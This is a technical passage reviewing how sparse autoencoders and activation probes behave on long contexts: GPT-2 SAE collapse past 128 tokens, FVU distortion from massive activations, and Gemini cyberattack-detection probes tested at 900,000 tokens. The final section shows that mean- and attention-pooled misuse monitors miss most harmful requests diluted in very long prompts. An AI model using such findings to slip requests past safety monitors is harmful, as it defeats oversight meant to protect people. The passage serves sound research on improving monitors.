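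All four measures stayed normal up to position 128 and then rose steeply. The SAEs became both less accurate and less sparse, so they were not trading one for the other. Those at layers 1 to 4 got worst. The last layer's SAE worked well until about position 200, while the one at layer 0, which reads the stream before any attention or MLP has run, worked well only up to its training length. Anders first checked only positions that were powers of two, so he skipped from 128 to 256, where the results were terrible. He found the good results up to 200 only when he plotted every position. With 100,000 tokens in sequences of 1,024, each position's average is based on only about 98 tokens, so the figure of 200 is rough, but the rise is far too large to be noise.

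Two question sets gave similar results. In each, the model has to predict a specific missing word. Anders and Bloom counted how often it still succeeded when they replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

| Test (1,000 questions each) | Context | Accuracy of GPT-2 small alone | With early-layer SAEs | With late-layer SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | short passages | 26.6% | slightly lower | clearly lower |
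| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 20 sentences | 41.9% | about 0% | about two thirds of the original |

The early-layer SAEs did the least damage on short passages and the most on long ones. The two tests also used different kinds of text, so length may not explain the whole reversal, but the reversal is consistent with the measurements on OpenWebText.

Changed activation size could in principle have caused all this. Anders and Bloom found, however, that average activation norms on OpenWebText were only very slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones, and that the norm did not predict the error. (They left out the first token.) Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, gives a reason to expect this at layer 0. The position vectors of GPT-2 small, medium and large vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions,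 and they are nearly perpendicular to the token vectors, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. For perpendicular vectors, squared lengths add:

$$\lVert e + p \rVert^2 \approx \lVert e \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2$$

If the norm of $p$ barely changes, the norm of the sum depends almost entirely on the token, whatever its position. On the Children's Book Test, though, activation norms at layers 2 to 5 varied enormously between prompts even without an SAE, and the model lost the most probability on the right answer where the norms were high. Differences in norm are therefore a poor explanation for the failure on web text, but they may have contributed to the near-zero accuracy on the children's books.

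### Inside the first layer's autoencoder

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, looked for the cause in the layer 0 SAE. Their note came from only a few days' work, but they could test this SAE unusually completely because each activation there is the sum of one token vector and one position vector. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million possible inputs. They could feed any of these directly to the SAE instead of sampling text, where late positions might happen to contain harder words.

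They hypothesised that each feature responds either to the token or to the position, but not to both:

$$f_i(e + p) = g_i(e) + h_i(p), \quad \text{with } g_i = 0 \text{ or } h_i = 0$$

They found the position features by averaging each feature's strength over all tokens at each of the first 128 positions and taking the highest of the 128 averages as its score. The score is high for a feature that is active at a particular position whatever the word, and low for a feature that responds to a particular word, because it is inactive for nearly every other word. The scores fell off quickly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 features encoded position. The strength of these features hardly varied with the token, so the hypothesis held almost perfectly.

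The first few positions each had one or more features of their own, while later positions shared features that each covered a range of positions. The training objective would favour this pattern, because neighbouring position vectors are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages separate features for nearly identical directions.

Past position 128, both position features and token features became unreliable. Position features that normally mark a narrow early range activated again, so the SAE's output at a late position indicated a much earlier one. Token features, which had been stable up to position 128, became noisy, and some activated on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also activated on the word fragment "leep" late in a text.

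The geometry of the position vectors probably explains the first of these errors. Yedidia (2023) showed in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* that three dimensions capture 90% of the variation among GPT-2 small's position vectors, which trace out a helix in those dimensions. A feature's encoder takes a dot product with the activation, and along a helix a dot product rises and falls like a wave. Chughtai and Lau saw such waves in the position features' scores, measured before the SAE sets negative values to zero. Within the first 128 positions, each wave rises above zero only once, so the feature seems to mark a single range of positions. The helix continues for another 896 positions, where the wave can rise above zero again.

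The training range was also a poor sample of the helix. Yedidia found that the first 100 or so vectors are more widely spaced than the rest and partly lie in different dimensions. Removing them left a much cleaner helix. For an SAE trained on 128 positions, therefore, only about 28 came from the regular part.

### Two sources of error

Chughtai and Lau attribute the reconstruction error to two things. The first is that the SAE has no features for the position vectors after 128, so it cannot rebuild that part of the activation. The second is interference, in which the unfamiliar position vector changes the scores of features that have nothing to do with it. Before negative values are zeroed, a feature's score is

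$$w_i \cdot e + w_i \cdot p + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_i$ its offset. During training, the SAE can adjust $w_i$ and $b_i$ so that the position term never activates a token feature by mistake, but only for the 128 positions in its data.

As an invented example, suppose the arrow feature has an offset of −2, an arrow adds 5 to its score, and "leep" adds 1. If the position term stays between −0.5 and 0.5 over the first 128 positions, arrows score at least 2.5 there and "leep" scores at most −0.5, which the SAE sets to zero. If the position term is 2 at position 600, "leep" scores 1 and the arrow feature activates.

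The same thing can happen to thousands of features at the same position. If a position vector wrongly activates 1% of the SAE's features, it adds about 246 active features per token. Anders and Bloom put the normal L0 of a good SAE at about 10 to 60. Each wrongly active feature adds its direction to the reconstruction.

Interference appears to be the larger error. An SAE that rebuilt the token vector perfectly but left out the position vector would have a squared error of $\lVert p \rVert^2$, which is less than the squared length of the whole activation. A random vector of the same length as the activation would typically have a squared error of twice the activation's squared length, because the two vectors would be nearly perpendicular. Chughtai and Lau report that past 128 tokens the SAE did significantly worse than such a random vector. Missing directions cannot produce an error that large,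 so most of it must come from features that are active when they shouldn't be.

Adding features for the missing positions would not be enough to repair the SAE if the existing token features kept their old directions and offsets. Chughtai and Lau think that training the SAE a little further on activations from longer texts might fix both problems, since it would also adjust the old features, but they did not try it.

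### Whether position explains the later layers

The layer-0 result may not extend to the other SAEs. In the comments on Anders and Bloom's post, one reader asked whether the problem was entirely that the SAEs cannot represent the position vectors. Anders agreed about layer 0, where he could see no other explanation. He doubted it for later layers, because activations there are about ten times as large, so the original position vector makes up only a small part of them. Another commenter expected position to be part of the problem but not most of it, arguing that the encoder has learned to distinguish between many similar features in familiar data and does this less well on any unfamiliar input.

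Anders's argument assumes that the position vector keeps its original size while everything else grows around it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide measurements that count against this, although they were not studying SAEs. They computed GPT-2's positional vectors at every layer from 6,400 texts, by the same averaging that Dong and colleagues used on TinyLlama, but with the overall mean subtracted. They then compared how much these vectors vary along their strongest direction with how much the full activations vary along theirs. A ratio near 1 means that the strongest pattern of variation in the activations is almost purely positional. These are the ratios on OpenWebText, over sequences of 512 tokens and without the first token:

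| Layers completed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.480 | 0.075 |

Song and Zhong also found that activations grow elevenfold in GPT-2's first layer, which agrees with Anders's observation, but the positional part grows with them. The activations before and after the first layer are nearly perpendicular, so the model must be adding positional information to the residual stream again, in new directions and at a larger scale. An SAE at layer 3 could therefore receive large, unfamiliar positional vectors past position 128, even though the original ones have become negligible.

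The low ratio after the last layer is also consistent with the last SAE's better performance on longer text. But the ratio doesn't fully match the pattern of SAE failures, because position is about as prominent at layers 5 to 8 as at layers 1 to 4, where the SAEs failed worst. The ratio describes only the strongest direction, so a value of 0.98 doesn't mean that position makes up 98% of an activation.

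*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and plotted average feature strength against position. The averages rose and fell about twice over the 1,024 positions at most layers, and about four times at layers 1 to 3. The pattern disappeared when the author set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them, so position vectors affect SAE features well beyond layer 0. However, both changes also made the language model much worse, and an effect on average feature strength does not establish an effect on reconstruction error. The author speculates that position features in the early layers cause the doubled frequency.

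The reader who raised the question also proposed adding the position vector by hand to the SAE's reconstruction to see whether the error goes away. Anders thought this test valuable and suggested a variant in which the SAE reconstructs only the token vector and the experimenter adds the position vector afterwards. Nobody in the discussion reported a result.

Adding the position vector afterwards would supply the missing direction, but the encoder would still receive the unfamiliar input, so the interference would remain. Removing the vector beforehand would prevent the interference, but Anders expected this to go badly because the encoder was never given inputs without a position vector in training.

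Swapping positional vectors would avoid both difficulties. For a token at position 600, an experimenter could subtract that position's vector, add the one for position 64, run the SAE, and reverse the swap on the reconstruction. At later layers, Song and Zhong's averaged positional vectors could replace the original ones. If the error fell to its normal level, position would explain the failure at that layer. If it stayed high, the cause would have to be something the averages do not capture, such as position affecting different tokens in different ways.

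### What carries over to rotary models

The sharp break at the training length should not carry over to rotary models, because they have no learned position vectors that an SAE could fail to capture. For this reason, Chughtai and Lau thought their finding might matter little for modern models.

Gradual positional drift could still cause interference if it moved activations far enough in a new direction to activate the wrong features. Song and Zhong applied their measure to Llama 2 7B, which uses rotary encoding. The ratio at most layers was about 0.15 on OpenWebText, 0.06 on Wikipedia text and 0.22 on code, so position is much less prominent than in most of GPT-2, but not absent. The sequences were only 512 tokens long, so these results don't measure how far the positional part moves over 60,000 tokens.

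Gibson suggests that models might also form their own position signals, such as a representation of the current sentence's number, to help them attend within a sentence. A 1,024-token excerpt might contain about 50 sentences and a 60,000-token document about 3,000. If a rotary model tracked sentence numbers, most of those in the document would be outside the range that an SAE was trained on using such excerpts, much as later positions were for Bloom's SAEs. Gibson doesn't show that any model has such a representation.

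## Reconstruction error by position in larger models

In a model with rotary position encoding, an SAE's reconstructions should get worse only gradually at later positions, if at all, instead of collapsing just past the training length as they did in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues, and He and colleagues, all of whom build SAEs, have measured how reconstruction error changes with position in larger models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran a public SAE for Pythia-160M at three context lengths and found a flaw in the usual way of scoring reconstructions.

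| SAEs | Model | Training length of the tool (tokens) | Longest test (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 SAEs | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | probably 1,024 | 1,024 | probably 1 |
| Public Pythia SAE | Pythia-160M | probably 2,049 | 2,049 | probably 1 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |

Only the Llama Scope test clearly uses text longer than the training length. The other measurements provide a baseline for how much error varies at lengths seen in training. Without that baseline, readers could easily mistake ordinary variation for a failure on long text.

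### Error rises at the start of any text

Gao and colleagues reported that later tokens are harder to reconstruct even in 64-token sequences, and they suggest that activations at later positions contain more features. The activation at the third token can reflect only three tokens, while the activation at the fiftieth may also carry the topic, the language, the tone and the fact that a quotation is still open. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for both tokens, so it has to leave more out of the later one.

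Lieberum and colleagues followed the error over a longer stretch. They took SAEs with about 131,000 features from the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, ran them on 1,024-token sequences and averaged the error separately at each position, leaving out special tokens such as the start marker. The error was close to zero at the very beginning and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. After that, the curves differed:

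| What the SAE reads | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | keeps rising, but is essentially flat after about 100 tokens |
| MLP output | peaks around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | keeps rising and levels off more gradually than for attention |

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful when there is a lot of earlier text, while much of what MLPs compute involves short local patterns that need little context. This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion, since features from earlier text reach an activation through attention. The curves looked similar for other models, layers, SAE sizes and sparsity levels. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear effect of position, although it also seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens.

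The levelling off is encouraging, because error would keep climbing if every new sentence added features that stayed in the activation. But the Gemma Scope SAEs were probably trained on all 1,024 of these positions, so the plateau can't show what happens beyond them. A long coding session may also build up information that a short web excerpt doesn't contain, such as a plan and a list of failed attempts.

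The early rise also complicates comparisons. An average over a 1,024-token excerpt includes the opening tokens, which are easy to reconstruct. An average over the last 1,024 tokens of a long document excludes them, so it would be somewhat higher even if position had no effect after the plateau.

### Llama Scope at eight times its training length

The most direct test comes from He and colleagues. They took every document longer than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context language models, and cut it to that length. They then tracked mean squared error and L0 across token positions in the resulting 166 documents, which total about 1.3 million tokens.

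In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 0.0086, which is 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The degradation reportedly levels off at around 8,192 tokens. The increase is mild compared with the collapse in GPT-2 small.

The 12% rise is also small compared with Llama Scope's error on short text. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, Delisle and Tan measured FVUs between 0.32 and 0.42 for six of its SAEs, including 0.37 for one at a middle layer. If the variance of the activations stayed the same, a 12% rise would bring that 0.37 to about 0.42, so most of the SAE's error deep in a document would also be present near the start.

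The 12% probably understates the change slightly, because additional active features should reduce the error. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 with 32, 64 and 128 active features, the first doubling cut the FVU by 19% and the second by 24%. At those rates, going from 50 to 55 features should cut it by 3% or 4%. With L0 held at 50, Llama Scope's error might have risen by about 15%. This estimate is rough because it comes from a different model and from SAEs trained separately at each sparsity level.

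It's less clear that depth caused the increase, because L-Eval's documents are a different selection from the training text, which mixed web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer posts. The type of text can matter a good deal. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on parts of the Pile, a large text collection, delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. Llama Scope's L0 also varies between datasets. Delisle and Tan measured values of 29 to 35 on the short Wikipedia passages, compared with the average of 50 that He and colleagues set on training text. That gap is at least three times the rise from 50 to 55. It has no single clear cause, since the passages were both shorter than the training excerpts and different in style, and details of the set-up may have contributed.

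To separate the effect of the type of text from that of position in the context, an experimenter could run the last 1,024 tokens of each L-Eval document through the model without the preceding 7,168. If the error stayed 12% above its level on the training data, the type of text would be responsible, and if it fell to that level, position would be. He and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

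The ordinary rise in error at the start of a text may account for another part of the increase. The baseline of about 0.0077 is an average over whole training excerpts, including these early tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the error averages 0.0070 over the first 256 tokens and 0.0079 over the other 768. The overall average is still about 0.0077, but a late token should be compared with 0.0079, which makes the increase 9%.

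Even if the increase does come from depth, activations at token 8,000 may contain more features than those at token 1,000, rather than being unfamiliar to the SAE. In that case, an SAE trained on long documents would also reconstruct them less accurately. Fine-tuning Llama Scope on 8,192-token documents would help distinguish these explanations, because the increase should shrink only if the short training sequences were part of the cause. He and colleagues expect a little fine-tuning to help, but they left it for later work.

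Positional drift plausibly contributes to reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan fitted linear regressions to middle-layer activations and predicted the logarithm of a token's position with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Position is therefore readable from the activations of both models, which use rotary encoding. The passages had at most 128 tokens. If the logarithmic pattern continued beyond that length, activations would shift as much between tokens 1,024 and 8,192 as between tokens 16 and 128, since both are eightfold increases.

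The test stops at a sixteenth of the model's window, and the error further out depends on how one extends the curve:

| Assumed pattern beyond 1,024 tokens | Increase in error at 60,000 tokens | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further rise after 8,192 tokens | 12% | 12% |
| Same proportional rise with each doubling | 25% | 30% |
| Same absolute rise with each additional token | about 100% | about 220% |

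He et al. observed that the curve flattens, which is strong evidence against the last row. It is only weak evidence for the first row over the second, because a curve that rises by the same proportion with each doubling also looks increasingly flat when plotted against the number of tokens.

The averages also don't show whether individual features keep their meaning. If a feature for deception is normally active on one token in 100,000, it could stop working altogether at token 5,000 and the 12% would hardly change. He and colleagues did not measure delta loss on the long documents, so it is unknown whether the additional error affects anything the model uses.

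### How a few huge activations distort FVU

Reporting FVU instead of MSE when repeating this test on another model could be badly misleading, because in many models a few tokens have activations far larger than all the others. Researchers call these *massive activations* and connect them with attention sinks.

Massive activations in a given model point in nearly the same direction, so most of the variation among activations lies along that direction, called the *first principal component*, or PC1. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance across the middle layers of ten models. They call the rest the *content variance*. Their SAEs reconstructed the PC1 part almost perfectly, which is enough for an excellent FVU even if they reconstruct the content poorly.

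Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first is massive, and its activation lies 99 units from the average along PC1. Each of the other 99 lies 1 unit from the average in the opposite direction along PC1, and 1 unit away at right angles to PC1. This perpendicular part represents the token's content. The squared distances from the average are 9,801 for the massive token and 198 for the others combined, for a total of 9,999. If an SAE reconstructs the PC1 part exactly but makes a squared error of 0.3 on the content of each of the other 99 tokens, its total squared error is 29.7. The ordinary FVU is then 29.7 / 9,999 = 0.003, although the SAE misses 30% of the variance in content.

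In general, if PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

When the error along PC1 is negligible, the total is just the content FVU multiplied by $1-w_1$. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in Delisle and Tan's measurements. The figures below are for SAEs that they trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, with 64 active features:

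| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |

By total FVU, the SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B is by far the best of the four. By content FVU, it is the worst.

This affects comparisons between context lengths because the number of massive activations does not grow in proportion to text length. Suppose the toy text grows to 1,000 tokens but still has only one massive token, 100 units from the rest along PC1 as before. The SAE still misses exactly 30% of the content, but total FVU rises to 0.027, nine times its previous value. Someone looking only at total FVU would conclude that the SAE had failed on longer text.

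### A Pythia autoencoder at three lengths

Pythia models use rotary encoding, so their SAEs should work better on longer sequences than GPT-2's did. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. They ran it on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at each of three context lengths.

| Context length (tokens) | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
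|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU rises fivefold from short to long contexts, but content FVU falls by 8%, so the SAE reconstructs ordinary content slightly better in long contexts. The apparent deterioration comes entirely from PC1's shrinking share of the variance.

The shares themselves suggest why PC1 matters less in longer contexts. At 128 tokens, the variance along PC1 is about 7.1 times the content variance. Multiplied by the number of tokens in a context, this makes it equal to the content variance of roughly 900 tokens. The same calculation gives about 970 tokens for the 512-token contexts and 1,010 for the longest. Each context therefore contains about the same amount of massive activation whatever its length, and longer contexts dilute it. For a context of $N$ tokens,

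$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx \frac{N}{N+1000}\;\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Pythia-160M's window ends at 2,048 tokens, but the formula gives a rough estimate for a model with similar proportions and a longer window. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens would raise total FVU by 76%, even if the SAE reconstructed content equally well. That is about six times the increase He and colleagues measured over the same range.

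These results are weak evidence that Pythia SAEs generalise past their training length. Delisle and Tan don't give this SAE's training length, but it appears to be one of EleutherAI's, which were probably trained on contexts of 2,049 tokens. If so, the longest test would match the training data and the shorter ones would differ from it, which might explain why content FVU was lowest at 2,049 tokens. The longest test also used a different format, with articles joined end to end and separated by markers. In addition, 100,000 tokens make only about 49 contexts of that length.

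### Which measurements the distortion affects

Leaving out the first token is a common precaution, and in some models it is enough. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance on contexts of up to 128 tokens, first without the first position and then without any special tokens either:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
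| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first position works only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, the first principal component (PC1) still accounts for 91% of the variance after that position is removed.

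The collapse of the GPT-2 SAEs is not an artefact of this kind. Anders and Bloom left out the first token, which removes nearly all of the problem in GPT-2, and they measured plain squared error, which is not divided by variance. The Llama Scope result doesn't appear to be an artefact either, because it is also a plain squared error and the last 1,024 tokens of a document can't include the start marker. Delisle and Tan found content FVUs only 2% to 6% higher than total FVUs for the Llama Scope SAEs they tested.

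Gao and colleagues' rescaling also protects well, because it stops any token from dominating by size. Delisle and Tan measured content FVU and total FVU for one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones.

Newer suites are more exposed. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU was typically about twice total FVU, even without start and end markers. One SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B had a total FVU of 0.12 and a content FVU of 0.27. Qwen-Scope is a harder case, because its developers did not give the cutoff they used to filter out extreme norms. Delisle and Tan therefore evaluated its SAEs for Qwen3-8B both with and without activations more than five times the median norm. The two SAEs below have 50 active features:

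| Layer | Total FVU on all tokens | Total FVU without extreme norms | Content FVU without extreme norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The filter removed 0.8% of the tokens, about one per 128-token context. Including them pushes a reasonable SAE's FVU above 1 at layer 7, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. At layer 18, including them makes the SAE look better than it is on ordinary text, because the SAE recovers most of these tokens' enormous variance.

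Long contexts might not dilute these activations enough to make total FVU reliable. At layer 7, PC1 accounts for 99.71% of the variance when all tokens are included. If each context has one extreme token, that token contributes as much variance as about 43,000 ordinary tokens. In a 60,000-token session, it would still account for around 40% of the total variance.

Content FVU is not a complete replacement, because language models depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its average value, loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Using a separate average for each position returned Llama's loss to 2.60, so PC1 seems to do little in that model beyond marking the start of the text. An SAE could therefore reconstruct ordinary tokens well and still disrupt the model by reconstructing one sink token badly, since later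 tokens attend to it.

Delisle and Tan trained one set of GPT-2 SAEs on all activations and another without the extreme ones. On ordinary tokens, the two had almost the same total FVU, 0.094 and 0.093. But when they inserted the reconstructions into the model, the loss was 4.11 with the standard SAEs and 5.32 with the others. Delta loss on a long document could likewise reflect a badly reconstructed first token more than anything later in the context. Leaving the extreme activations untouched and replacing only the rest would avoid this.

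Another remedy, which Delisle and Tan call *bypass*, is to subtract the PC1 component before the activation enters the SAE, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This reduced content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. On massive tokens, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct PC1. Training on short excerpts probably makes this worse, since the first token is one in 128 training examples with 128-token excerpts, but would be only one in 60,000 tokens in a long session.

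None of these measurements reaches 16,000 tokens. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope only on 128-token contexts. A convincing test at 60,000 tokens would place the same passages at several positions in the context and report content FVU, L0 and delta loss at each. Estimating PC1 and the content variance once, on short contexts, would keep the denominator of content FVU from changing with context length.

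## Probes trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones

Researchers have tested probes on far longer text than they have SAEs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens. They trained most of these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses to catch misuse of Gemini.

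A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. A linear probe trained the same way but with a different pooling rule missed only 2% of the long attacks, although it raised many more false alarms. Much of the failure for this concept therefore comes from pooling, not representation drift. It is harder to tell whether drift adds to the failure, because the team did not report results by where in the prompt the request appeared.

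### The prompts

The training data consisted mainly of 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens each) and 1,206 short harmless ones. Every probe reads a single layer halfway through the model. For each type of probe, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions from different random starting points, kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set, and used the same set to choose the cutoff. The validation set contained only short prompts, so for most of the probes neither the training nor the cutoff was adapted to long prompts.

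To make long harmless prompts, the team took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini recall public code repositories with related content, and put that code before or after each request. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens and run up to 1,040,000, the most Gemini accepts. The team made the long attack prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of such a prompt.

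The number of long attack prompts is unclear. The paper lists 1,718 in the test set, but states that only 436 of the original 2,147 remained after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data. Nearly all the reported miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231, so one percentage point is probably about two prompts. The false alarm rates fit the stated 812 long harmless prompts.

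### Five pooling rules

A linear probe gives token $j$ a score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$, leaving out the offset. Mean pooling averages the scores of all $n$ tokens:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already warned in 2025 that mean pooling does worse on long inputs, because the dangerous part may be a very small fraction of the text. They were building probes at Anthropic to detect requests about biological weapons. Their remedy was to train the probe with mean pooling as before, but to compute a moving average at test time and take its highest value:

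$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}, \qquad S_{\text{moving}} = \max_j m_j$$

With their setting of $\alpha$ = 0.5, the latest four tokens make up 94% of the moving average, so the probe's score mostly depends on a few tokens at a time. In their tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier they tried, while the moving-average probe performed between the second and third smallest. They did not break the results down by prompt length, so it's unclear how much of the moving-average probe's improvement came from long inputs.

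Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first turns each activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. One learned direction, $q$, then sets the token's weight and another, $v$, sets its score:

$$S_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The probe sums the outputs of several such heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$. The small network makes the probe nonlinear.

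Hard-maximum pooling, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, drops the weights and takes each head's single highest-scoring token:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Rolling-window pooling applies attention pooling to every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head,

$$S_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

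This rule builds on *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which used the highest plain average over windows of 40 tokens.

### What length does to averages and maxima

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +10, while every other token scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the mean score is (1,000 − 900) / 1,000 = +0.1, just above a cutoff of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same token scores, the mean is (1,000 − 899,900) / 900,000, or about −1.0, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get.

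A lower cutoff would hardly help, because the request raises the mean score by 1,100 / $n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That is 1.1 at 1,000 tokens but 0.0012 at 900,000. The average scores of two harmless collections of code probably differ by much more than 0.0012.

Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose $q \cdot y$ is higher by 5 on the request's tokens than on the other tokens. In the 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 94% of the weight and the pooled score is +9.4. In the 900,000-token prompt, it gets 1.6% of the weight and the score is −0.8. The advantage would have to exceed 6.8 to keep the score above 0 at that length. Training on short prompts does little to push the advantage that high, because 5 is already more than enough for short prompts.

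A maximum avoids dilution entirely, since the request's best token scores +10 however much code surrounds it. But its false alarms multiply with length, even for a probe far more accurate than the earlier example's, which wrongly fired on one harmless token in 10,000. At one in a million, again with independent errors, the chance of at least one error in a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

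The chance of a false positive is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. A probe could therefore look excellent on short prompts but wrongly flag most prompts of the longer length.

Windows are a compromise between the two. If a false alarm required two errors among ten neighbouring tokens, and errors were independent, the false alarm rate at 900,000 tokens would fall from 59% to less than 0.001%. The benefit in practice will be much smaller, because real errors cluster and attention weights can let one token dominate its window.

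### What happened at 900,000 tokens

In the table, a miss is an attack prompt that the probe did not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that it flagged. The short harmless prompts are ordinary coding requests.

| Probe and pooling | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
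| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with hard maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean-pooled linear probe caught 0.9% of the long attacks and flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, so it could barely distinguish between them. The probe with ordinary attention pooling also failed because it rarely flagged long prompts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes trigger too often on long contexts, but their own figures show the opposite.

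The hard maximum caught every long attack but flagged between two fifths and four fifths of ordinary long prompts, which made it useless as a monitor. More heads seem to make this worse. MultiMax had a false alarm rate on long prompts of 7.76% with the default ten heads and 82.14% with 20. One possible reason is that the formula lets each head pick its own highest-scoring token from anywhere in the prompt, so 20 unrelated tokens can add up to a high score. Chance may also explain part of the difference. MultiMax results varied a great deal between random starting points, and the team chose among these using short prompts, which can't show whether a probe tends to raise false alarms on long ones.

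The team chose rolling-window attention for its further experiments. This probe's false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.23% on long ones, which contain hundreds of thousands more tokens. If errors were independent and the short prompts had about 1,000 tokens each, the rate on long prompts would have exceeded 99%. The errors must therefore be heavily concentrated in a few prompts, and assuming independence greatly overestimates this probe's false alarm rate on long prompts.

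All these figures depend on the cutoff. The team set it by a formula that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with a ratio of 50, which leads to stricter cutoffs:

| Probe and pooling, stricter cutoff | Misses, short | Misses, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 29.93% | 100% | 0.0% |
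| Linear, moving average | 18.10% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
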